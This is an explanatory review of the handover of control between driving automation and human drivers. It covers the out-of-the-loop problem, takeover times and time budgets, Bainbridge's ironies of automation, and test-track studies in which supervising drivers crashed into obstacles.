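# Handing control between automation and human drivers: more reliable automation or adaptive automation

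## What does it mean for a driver to be out of the loop?

Driving automation steers a car and controls its speed in place of a human driver. Most systems work only under certain conditions, so a person still sits at the wheel to drive where the automation cannot and to take over when it fails. Since the 1970s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have found that people who hand a task to a machine are slow to take it back. They call such a person "out of the loop".

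A driver switches on the automation at a motorway slip road, and for half an hour the car holds its lane and its distance from the traffic ahead. The driver watches the road closely at first, then only glances up now and then. The car then reaches road works, where temporary yellow lines cross the old white ones. Because it finds its lane by detecting painted markings, it begins to follow the wrong line. According to *The road to automated driving* (Martens and van den Beukel, 2013), automated lane keeping may fail when several sets of markings are close together, when markings are missing or poor, or when the road is wet. The driver now has to notice the drift, work out which lines count and where the other vehicles are, choose between steering and braking, and act. A driver who had been steering all along would already know most of what this driver has to work out.

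### In, on and out of the loop

The phrase "out of the loop" comes from engineering, where a control loop is a cycle of sensing a system's state, comparing it with a goal and acting to correct it. A person steering a car completes this loop with their eyes and hands. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, trace one of the earliest uses to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which described planes that a computer could direct with the controller "left out of the loop". By the time the phrase was applied to road vehicles, it had two meanings. Some researchers used it for a driver with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, and others for a driver who had stopped watching the traffic. Merat and colleagues wrote for a working group of researchers and car-industry specialists from Europe, North America and Japan, whose members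 also disagreed about what the loop was.

Their definition keeps both meanings and treats physical control and monitoring separately. A driver who physically controls the vehicle and monitors the driving situation is in the loop. A driver who has given up physical control but still monitors is on the loop. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, and strictly this includes someone who steers while reading a message. When the car is driving, a driver is out of the loop if they are not watching the road well enough to take over promptly.

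Merat and colleagues tie monitoring to situation awareness, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do next. At the road works, a driver might see the yellow lines (perception) without realising that they replace the white ones (comprehension), or realise this but still not expect the lorry alongside to move across (projection). On a familiar road, experienced drivers do much of their monitoring without conscious effort.

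The three states are points on a continuum. For example, a car that steers but passes forces back through the wheel keeps its driver partly in the steering loop. Driving also consists of several nested loops: holding lane and speed from moment to moment, planning manoeuvres over seconds or minutes, and finding a route over minutes or hours. Automation can take over the inner loops and leave the driver the outer one, so the driver on the motorway may know which exit to take without knowing what is in the next lane.

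Researchers cannot observe awareness directly, so they infer it from late or clumsy responses and from where drivers look. Louw (2017), in *The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reports an experiment by Carsten and colleagues in which drivers kept their eyes on the centre of the road 72% of the time when driving manually and 53% of the time under automation. The 53% figure covers only the 24 drivers who did not spend the automated drive using a DVD player. Louw cautions that looking away more makes a loss of awareness likely but does not measure it.

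### Causes

Experiments on vigilance, going back to Mackworth's in 1950, found that people get worse at detecting infrequent signals the longer they watch. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews the evidence from aviation. In one set of incident reports to NASA, 77% of the cases that suggested over-reliance on automation also involved a probable lapse of vigilance. In a flight simulator, pilots using a highly automated system tended to think about unrelated matters when they had nothing to do, instead of planning the flight ahead.

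Boredom and fading alertness may be separate problems. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), twelve volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot display for about 90 minutes. They waited between 8 and 92 seconds for each event that required a response, and reacted more slowly after longer waits. Blinks, fixations and eyelid opening changed differently with the length of the wait than with time spent on the task, which suggests that a person can disengage while still alert. However, twelve people watching a screen is thin evidence, and their longest wait was far shorter than half an hour on a motorway.

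Overtrust can also take a driver out of the loop. A driver who believes the car can handle more than it can has a reason to stop checking, even when wide awake. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which participants had to catch the failures of an automated monitoring system. Participants missed many more failures when they also had two manual tasks than when supervising the automation was their only job. They could still watch the automation but had put their attention on the other tasks, which for a driver often means a phone.

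Even a driver who keeps watching the road can lose some understanding of what is happening. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, distinguish direct control from passive information processing. Someone in direct control plans, decides, selects a response and carries it out, while a passive processor observes what another controller has done and agrees or disagrees. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) applies this distinction to the driver on the loop, who may see what is happening but understand it less well than a driver who is steering. If so, telling drivers to watch the road solves only part of the problem.

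Automation also removes feedback. A driver who steers feels the camber of the road, the grip of the tyres and the pull of a crosswind, but loses most of those sensations when the car makes the corrections. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for an engine that was gradually losing power. The crew did not know how serious the problem had become until the autopilot stopped compensating, and the jet fell thousands of feet before they recovered it near the surface of the Pacific. A lane-keeping system that steadily corrects for a soft tyre could hide the fault from a driver in the same way.

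Skill fades more slowly than attention. Louw cites a 2013 safety alert in which the US Federal Aviation Administration reported a rise in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge had already included among her "ironies of automation" the fact that operators are left to handle emergencies with skills they no longer practise. Lost skill cannot explain much of what goes wrong after a single half-hour of automated driving, but it could matter a good deal for someone who has let the car do most of the driving for years.

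Much of this account comes from research on cockpits, control rooms and laboratory displays. Merat and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers still had to confirm many of these effects for cars, particularly in real traffic and over the long term.

### Endsley and Kiris's experiment

Much of this literature builds on Endsley and Kiris's *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The experimenters varied how much the program decided. In the manual condition, participants decided alone. In the intermediate conditions, the program gave advice, acted once the participant agreed, or acted unless the participant vetoed it. Under full automation, it decided everything. Then the program failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

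After the failure, low situation awareness accompanied the slower decisions, and the amount of awareness participants lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a review of flight-deck automation, summarises the result by saying that full automation reduced awareness and intermediate automation could make up for the loss. The loss was mainly in comprehension, as participants still took in basic information. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause.

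*Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of loop metaphors, points out that Endsley and Kiris were writing mainly about a loop of information and only secondarily about a loop of control. That fits their use of decision time as a measure, since it reflects how quickly a driver works out what to do at the road works but is a poor guide to how well the driver then steers.

Later work included the physical side of the task. Kaber and Endsley asked thirty students to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, under ten divisions of labour between person and computer. In each failure trial, the automation failed at three random moments, and the students had to work by hand for a minute each time. While the automation worked, they eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. However, *Level of automation effects on performance,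 situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reported that students recovered worse from automation failures when the computer had relieved them of carrying out the task. A driver carries out a plan by steering and braking, so lane keeping and automatic speed control take over this same part of the work.

The 1999 results also complicate the earlier finding, because situation awareness was higher when the computer selected among the options, even though the person was doing less. A driver's awareness seems to depend on which part of the task the machine takes over, as well as how much.

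### Who watches the road, and who is the backup?

Carmakers and regulators commonly classify driving automation using levels published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Three of these levels matter most for handovers, and two questions are enough to tell them apart.

| Level | Who watches the road? | Who is the backup? |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2: supervised automation | The driver, throughout | The driver, at any moment |
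| Level 3: conditional automation | The car, within set conditions | The driver, after a takeover request |
| Level 4: high automation | The car, within set conditions | The car, which reaches a safe state without the driver's help |

A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but it is designed for a driver who stays on the loop, supervising it. A Level 3 car lets the driver leave the loop, but relies on them to resume driving when it signals them to with a takeover request. In a Level 4 car, the driver can safely be out of the loop for as long as the set conditions last. Merat and colleagues therefore treat being out of the loop as a human factors problem only where the design relies on the driver to supervise or take over. One car may offer several levels on a single trip, so the driver also has to know which is active.

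The levels of automation describe what drivers should be doing. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) proposes a parallel description of what drivers actually do: who is steering, who is controlling speed, and how much the driver is monitoring, on a scale from 0 (asleep, for example) to 1 (fully aware of the situation). Two people in identical Level 2 cars can be in different driving states if one watches the road throughout and the other watches it now and then. Both cars are designed to have the driver as a backup, but only the first driver is acting as one.

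### Kinds of handover

Writers use "takeover", "handover" and "handback" loosely. *When terminology hinders research* treats takeover and handover as parallel processes within every transfer, since one party takes control while the other gives it up. In the broader sense, a handover is the whole transfer of control between driver and automation, in either direction.

Handovers differ first in who starts them and who ends up in control. *A review and framework of Control Authority Transitions in automated driving* gets four types from these two distinctions:

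- The driver starts it and the driver gets control, as when someone brakes because the car is following too closely.
- The driver starts it and the automation gets control, as at the slip road.
- The automation starts it and the driver gets control, as after a takeover request.
- The automation starts it and the automation gets control, as when a car intervenes because its driver has stopped responding.

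Lu and colleagues reach six types of transfer by dividing the driver-initiated ones into optional transfers, such as braking out of preference, and mandatory transfers, such as braking because the car is about to hit something.

The safety of a transfer depends partly on its direction. Louw argues that handing control to the automation is usually easier than taking it back, because a driver who is steering already has a fair grasp of the situation and can choose the moment. The one dangerous exception is when the driver presses the button, wrongly believes the automation has come on, and lets go. A driver taking control back may have to rebuild awareness first, perhaps in a hurry.

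How quickly the driver must take over depends on how early the warning comes. *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* (Wintersberger, Green and Riener, 2017) distinguishes scheduled handovers from imminent ones, and the road works could produce either. If the car's map already shows them, the car can plan the handover several kilometres ahead. If its cameras detect the confusing lines only on approach, it has to issue a takeover request at short notice. The time budget is the time between that request and the moment the automation can no longer cope.

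The drive described earlier was worse, because the car took the wrong line for the correct one and gave no signal. A silent failure like this leaves no time budget in the usual sense, since the driver's only warning is the car's own movement. The driver has to start what Lu and colleagues call a mandatory transfer, and must first notice that one is necessary. Supervised automation depends on drivers doing this, whereas conditional automation depends on the car detecting its own limits in time to request a takeover.

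### Two strategies

One strategy is to make the automation more reliable, so that the car needs its driver less often. Engineers can program it to recognize temporary markings, add sensors that detect the stationary objects some cruise-control radars miss, and widen the range of roads and weather in which it works. According to Martens and van den Beukel, such efforts often rest on the idea that the human is the unpredictable element and that a fail-safe technical system removes it. This strategy does not depend on keeping the driver attentive. The driver may be as far out of the loop as before on any given trip, but fewer trips require the driver to take over. Taken far enough, the strategy leads to high automation, where the car itself provides the backup instead of the driver.

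The other strategy is adaptive automation, which grew out of the idea that a person who keeps some of the work stays partly in the loop. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* makes that case for a medium degree of automation, which should preserve awareness and manual skill while still lightening the load. Unlike a fixed medium level, adaptive automation varies the driver's share of the work during the drive, according to the driver's state, the situation or a schedule. On the half-hour motorway drive, a car following a schedule might return the steering to the driver after ten minutes and again after twenty, for a few minutes each time. The driver would then reach the road works having recently steered through traffic.

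## How long does a driver need to take back control?

Under either strategy, drivers will sometimes have to take over, and the car has to warn them early enough. In experiments, drivers typically make their first deliberate braking or steering input two to three seconds after a takeover request. This interval is called the takeover time. Drivers usually need longer than that to understand the traffic around them, and even longer to steady the car.

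### From the request to a steady car

Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet when a Level 3 car detects that its lane is blocked and sounds a takeover request. The driver has to notice the signal, look up, get hands and feet to the controls, work out what is happening, choose a response, carry it out and then steady the car. Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022), in *PADA-AD Test*, divide this process into perception, awareness, decision and action, and note that some parts may overlap. For example, a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for what triggered the alarm.

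The physical steps of taking back control are quick. Gold, Damböck and colleagues timed them in a driving simulator in *Take over!* (2013). According to the summary in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), drivers looked away from their tablet task after about 0.5 seconds and had their hands on the wheel after about 1.5. They scanned the mirrors only after about 3 seconds, when the average driver had already begun to brake or steer.

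Drivers can be physically ready to take control before they understand the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), cites two experiments in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A driver who quickly takes hold of the wheel has noticed the takeover request but may not have seen the lorry in the next lane. Liang and colleagues therefore end takeover time at the first conscious input, which researchers usually take to be a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Gold and colleagues chose those thresholds because smaller inputs only stabilise the car. Even a deliberate input marks only the start of a response, and a driver may brake hard without knowing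 what is behind the car.

To find out how long understanding takes, Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic, seen from the driver's seat and lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their speeds relative to their own car. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, until the improvement levelled off at about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds. This test may require more than a takeover does, since a driver can avoid one stopped car without a complete map of the traffic. But a driver who wants to change lanes needs to know how fast the car behind is approaching, and participants were slowest to learn relative speed. In a simulator experiment by Samuel and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues cite, drivers needed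 at least 8 seconds' notice to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as they did when driving themselves.

Steadying the car is the slowest part of taking back control. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had twenty people answer trivia questions on a tablet in a large moving simulator until the car signalled them to take over. The researchers then tracked speed, steering, lane position and gaze in five-second intervals for a minute. Drivers returned to normal performance 15 to 25 seconds after physically taking over. In an earlier experiment by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering.

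Extra notice can help even when nothing on the road is urgent. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues gave sixteen drivers either 5 or 50 seconds' warning that a simulated traffic-jam system was about to switch off. The drivers could not take over early, so the experimenters knew exactly how much notice each one had. In the first minute of manual driving, drivers controlled their speed better and had a more appropriate awareness of the situation after the long warning. When they had not been playing a tablet game, they also did better on both measures, but surprisingly steered worse for the first ten seconds.

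### Five seconds or seven?

Gold and colleagues tested how early a car must ask an inattentive driver to take over. They told 32 BMW employees that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked them to take over. The participants then rode in a simulated car for about 15 minutes at up to 120 km/h, working at intervals on a visual search task. Without warning, the vehicle in front swerved, revealing an accident that blocked the lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and half had 7. A separate group drove the same route manually, with no alarm.

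| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First braking, mean (standard deviation) | 2.06 s (0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) |
| First steering, mean (standard deviation) | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) |
| Peak acceleration after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with more time reacted later. They spent part of the extra two seconds deciding and the rest on the manoeuvre, and they braked less often. Three drivers in the 5-second group either stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first. The middle lane was empty, but some of these drivers could have crashed if a car had been in their blind spot.

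Peak acceleration is a measure of takeover quality, or how safely and smoothly a driver handles the situation after taking over. High values mean the driver braked or swerved hard. Drivers coming out of automation reached two to three times the peak acceleration of those who had been driving all along. Even when automated drivers were given 7 seconds and had more time left after their first input than manual drivers given 5 seconds, they manoeuvred more violently. Gold and colleagues concluded that two more seconds could not fully make up for having been out of the loop.

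The experiment was small, and after exclusions the researchers analysed only 28 automated drives and 13 manual ones. The difference in acceleration between the 5-second and 7-second groups was not statistically significant. The evidence that both groups drove worse than manual drivers is stronger than the evidence that 7 seconds is safer than 5. Later studies still commonly gave drivers 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite work by Eriksson and Stanton suggesting that this may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers.

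### Average drivers and slow ones

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean takeover times for the 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it shows how long people will wait when they don't need to hurry.

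That standard deviation describes how much the averages differed between conditions. Drivers within the same condition also differ from one another, and they differ more when the average is slow. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between a condition's mean and its standard deviation. Liang and colleagues add that takeover times are typically skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. They tabulate an experiment by Melcher and colleagues in which drivers at 100 km/h had 10 seconds to take over. The median takeover time was 3.5 seconds, and times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds.

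The slowest responses matter most for safety. A time budget that suits the average driver could be too short for a large minority, and a carmaker selling hundreds of thousands of cars has to plan for responses that an experiment with thirty people will probably never record. Zhang and colleagues point out that published averages also leave out some of the worst cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time. They warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or to set a general safe time budget, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver asleep at the wheel.

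Researchers who do recommend budgets disagree widely, with recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds in the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate. They subtract typical takeover times from these recommendations and find an average of 6.00 seconds left for the manoeuvre, compared with 2.65 seconds for the takeover itself. This suggests that most of a budget should come after the driver's first input. The exact figure deserves less weight, because in eight of the eleven experiments the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the recommendations depend partly on which budgets the researchers chose to test.

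A very long budget also has drawbacks. Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve as the budget grows, peak and then slowly decline, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They have not yet measured this curve, and the evidence on where the peak lies is mixed. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable, whereas the older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds over 15. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the type of handover. Forty-five seconds is reasonable notice of a motorway exit, but a car can rarely give that much warning of a crash around a bend. Liang and colleagues favour budgets that the car adjusts to the driver and the situation.

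### What makes takeovers slower or worse

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of one change at a time.

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without a task | +1.19 s* |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s* |
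| A hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s* |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

The time budget has the largest effect in the table, but a longer takeover time is not always worse. Drivers in no hurry check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent, and some of the fastest responses involved dangerously hard braking or steering. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on manual driving between how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to. This distinction may also explain why they found no clear effect of age. Older people react more slowly, but they may drive more cautiously and so take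 over promptly even when they do not have to.

A handheld device causes a delay the driver can't avoid, because the driver has to put it down or move it out of the way. In one experiment, drivers took longer to move their arms from the task to the controls than to perceive and process the request. Watching a screen fixed to the dashboard delays the driver much less. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted or head-up display instead.

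Traffic can slow a driver's return to control because there is more to look at and there are fewer ways to avoid a hazard. Liang and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers without a secondary task (an activity other than driving) took 2.58 seconds on an empty road, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. During a phone conversation, the times were 2.76, 3.70 and 3.66 seconds, so traffic slowed these drivers far more than the conversation did.

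Radlmayr (2020) came to a similar view in *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. In one of his simulator experiments, drivers spent prolonged periods under automation, and in another they did various secondary tasks. The situation on the road strongly affected how well they took over. The long automated drives and the secondary tasks both changed the drivers' state, but those changes did not affect their performance. In the pooled data, takeover time and braking depended heavily on the individual, so some people may be slow to take over regardless of what they were doing beforehand.

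This does not show that drowsiness is harmless, because a person can become less alert during a long simulator session without being close to falling asleep. The few experiments in which drivers had their eyes closed found delays of more than a second. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness itself in their analysis because most studies did not record it. A driver who is asleep has to wake up before starting any of the other steps, and the averages give almost no information about how long that takes.

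Secondary tasks may also do more harm outside the laboratory, where people choose them. Most experimenters assign each driver a single task. In *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 32 drivers do an assigned task on some simulator drives and let them choose tasks and switch between them on others. In the 20 seconds before a takeover request, drivers typically did two different activities and never looked at the traffic when they could choose, but typically glanced at it once when they had an assigned task. With a free choice, they trusted the automation more (a median of 78 out of 100, against 71) and felt less ready to take over (52 against 62).

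Wang and colleagues then examined whether deeper involvement in a task went with a worse takeover. The link between involvement and collisions differed between the two kinds of drive. So did the link with sideways acceleration, which was stronger when drivers chose their own tasks. The link with reaction time did not differ significantly. The number of tasks and the timing of the last switch also helped predict how well drivers took over. If these results hold up in larger studies, experiments with one assigned task may give a fair idea of how fast drivers respond but underestimate how badly some of them then drive.

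Practice shortens response times by almost as much as using a handheld device lengthens them. Drivers responded about a second faster in their second takeover than in their first. Most of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the recorded times come from drivers who had recently practised. The response time of an owner who has to take over twice a year will be closer to that of a first takeover.

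### A 7-second budget at 100 km/h

At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres every second, so a 7-second time budget gives the driver about 194 metres. If an obstacle blocks the whole lane and the driver must change lanes without slowing down, the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds uses up 75 of those metres before the car begins to respond.

The lane change takes time too. If the sideways acceleration builds up and reverses smoothly, the lane change takes T = √(2πd/a), where d is the sideways distance and a is the peak sideways acceleration. Schömig and colleagues use lanes 3.75 metres wide. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, the manual drivers with 7 seconds reached a peak of about 1.8 m/s². With these values, the lane change takes 3.6 seconds, during which the car travels another 100 metres.

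| Takeover time | Distance left at first input | Margin after the lane change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s (average of all conditions) | 119 m | 19 m |
| 3.6 s (average with a handheld device) | 94 m | 6 m too short |
| 6.7 s (slowest driver in the 10-second experiment) | 8 m | 92 m too short |

The average driver finishes with 19 metres, or 0.7 seconds, to spare. In that time the driver would also have to check the mirrors and the blind spot. The driver who was holding a device has to swerve more sharply or brake. Stopping within 94 metres takes a firm but possible deceleration of about 4 m/s², which may surprise the driver behind. The slowest driver can neither steer round the obstacle nor stop in time. That driver had 10 seconds in the original experiment and might have responded faster with only 7, so the last row shows a possible danger rather than the expected outcome.

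The calculation also assumes that the next lane is free. In some of the test scenarios that Schömig and colleagues designed, a car in that lane is 20 metres behind and approaching at 113 km/h. It needs more than five seconds to draw level. The driver can't pull out in front of it or keep the same speed until it passes, so has to brake before changing lanes. Their procedure allows drivers 8 seconds, set as 221 metres at 100 km/h, so that they have time to take such things into account.

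The time budget also determines how far ahead the car must detect obstacles. To issue a request 194 metres before an obstacle, the car must already have detected it and determined that it cannot cope. If that takes one second, its sensors have to pick up the obstacle at 222 metres. The slowest driver in the table, making an unhurried lane change, would need 10.3 seconds, or 286 metres, and the extra second of processing raises that to 314 metres. These distances are shorter at lower speeds. At 60 km/h, the car takes almost 12 seconds to cover 194 metres. Zhang and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors, or radio messages from other vehicles, which can warn of a hazard that is still out of sight.

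### From simulators to roads

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Drivers in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, which may slow their responses. But they may also respond faster because they know they are in an experiment, often get a practice request beforehand, and seldom go long without something happening. Zhang and colleagues expect simulators to show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size in seconds. Takeover times did not clearly differ between simple and more realistic simulators, but neither kind puts drivers in danger.

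There is less evidence from real vehicles, and the results are mixed. Schwarz and colleagues describe a test-track study, funded by the US road safety regulator, in which drivers responded to an urgent alert in 2.3 seconds, or 2.1 when there was also a visible threat, which is close to the simulator results. When the alert came in stages with a countdown, drivers took 17 seconds on average. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. If the people at the wheel were test drivers watching for faults, as is usual in such trials, they were on the loop, and their times are a poor guide to how quickly an owner absorbed in a film would respond.

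Simulators are therefore good for comparing conditions, such as a handheld screen and a mounted one. They provide weaker evidence that a particular time budget is safe, because that depends on rare, slow responses by unpractised drivers who were not expecting a request to take over.

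## Does more reliable automation make the driver a worse backup?

Automation that fails less often gives its driver less practice at taking over. Suppose someone drives 15,000 km a year with supervised automation. If it makes a serious error every 500 km, the driver corrects about 30 errors a year. If it makes one every 50,000 km, the driver has to correct one about every three years and can reasonably expect nothing to go wrong on any given trip. That driver may handle each error much worse, even though the automation is better.

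### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong, and both tasks get harder as the system improves.

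Manual skill fades without use. Experienced operators can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and make the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that judgements of how much to adjust, and when, suffer most from lack of practice, so an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. An operator in this position also has trouble telling a fault in the plant from the effects of their own clumsy correction. Takeovers tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than normal operation.

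Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who has to act within seconds has very little information to go on.

Watchfulness declines too. Bainbridge concluded from the vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when it fails, and operators do not check equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to log readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Vigilance also declines in driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-minute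 experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers' ability to tell hazardous events from harmless ones declined more under supervised automation than in manual driving.

Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Carmakers can't require their customers to train on a simulator, as plant managers can with their operators.

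One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, which resembles adaptive automation that follows a schedule. Bainbridge advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Bainbridge gave operators no role in failures that develop without warning within a few seconds, which is how quickly many road emergencies develop. Bainbridge argued that such failures need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

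### Reliability and degree of automation

"Better" automation can mean automation that errs less often (higher reliability) or automation that does more of the task (a higher degree of automation). A cruise control that almost never fails is highly reliable but has a low degree of automation, while a prototype that steers, brakes and changes lanes but makes a mistake every few kilometres has a high degree of automation but low reliability. Reliability mainly affects what drivers expect, whereas the degree of automation affects what they do with their eyes, hands and minds. Evidence about one may not apply to the other, although writers on driving often cite it as if it did.

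The experiment mentioned earlier, in which people missed more automation failures when they also had manual tasks, mainly tested the effect of reliability. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a desktop flight simulation for four half-hour sessions while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. For some, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high reliability every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people using the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability made no difference when people had no other tasks.

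This experiment is a standard reference for the claim that people stop watching reliable machines, but its main comparison was between constant and changing reliability. It shows that people check a machine less when its reliability stays constant and they have other tasks to do. That fits a driver using a phone on a quiet motorway, but it does not establish that drivers pay less attention to a car that makes few errors than to one that makes many. The result also suggests that variation might help keep drivers attentive. Carmakers would not deliberately make lane keeping less reliable at intervals, but adaptive automation could vary how much of the driving the car does.

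The best-known evidence on the degree of automation is a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014), which combined 18 experiments from aviation, process control and similar work. As the automation did more, people performed better in routine operation and had a lower workload, but they lost situation awareness and coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions, and a car that steers and brakes by itself is well past that point.

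In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning disputed how widely the pattern applies. They tested professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation used, the lack of a measure of routine performance and the way the experiment assessed situation awareness. They also thought it might have had too few participants to detect an effect, and that the operators' own ratings partly supported the lumberjack effect. It remains uncertain how strongly the effect applies to practised people doing complex, familiar work. Most drivers are familiar with driving but not with supervising a car that drives itself.

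### Twenty-one crashes on a test track

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied the question in a real car in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They ran three experiments on a test track in Sweden with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed driving automation or worked as test drivers. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself almost perfectly and followed a lead car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag, which the participant's car would reach about three seconds later.

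In the first experiment, the car braked for the obstacle by itself, and the 30 participants received only brief instructions to supervise. Six steered away, but only one did so before the automatic braking began. At some point in the half-hour, 11 participants had looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds. One was asleep when the lead car swerved, and pressed the accelerator when the experimenters then asked for the brake.

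In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning, so participants had to act to avoid a crash. The researchers also tried to help them supervise the car better. In the second experiment, the 16 participants read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their own responsibility, and saw a reminder on the instrument display whenever they looked away for too long. In the third, the 60 participants had half an hour of training, most of them in a classroom some days before the drive. They watched videos of risky situations and were told explicitly that the car did not detect objects on the road. All 60 received reminders to watch the road, and half also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

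The reminders changed behaviour. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. Although participants in the second and third experiments had their eyes on the road 93% of the time shortly before the obstacle, compared with 76% in the first, many of them still crashed.

| Experiment | Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
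| Third | Training | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Training | Eyes | Dummy car | 3 of 15 |
| Third | Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Training | Eyes and hands | Dummy car | 5 of 15 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. In the third experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers with hands-on-wheel reminders crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without. These groups are too small to show that the reminders were useless, and the results are still compatible with a reduction in the crash rate of about 15 percentage points.

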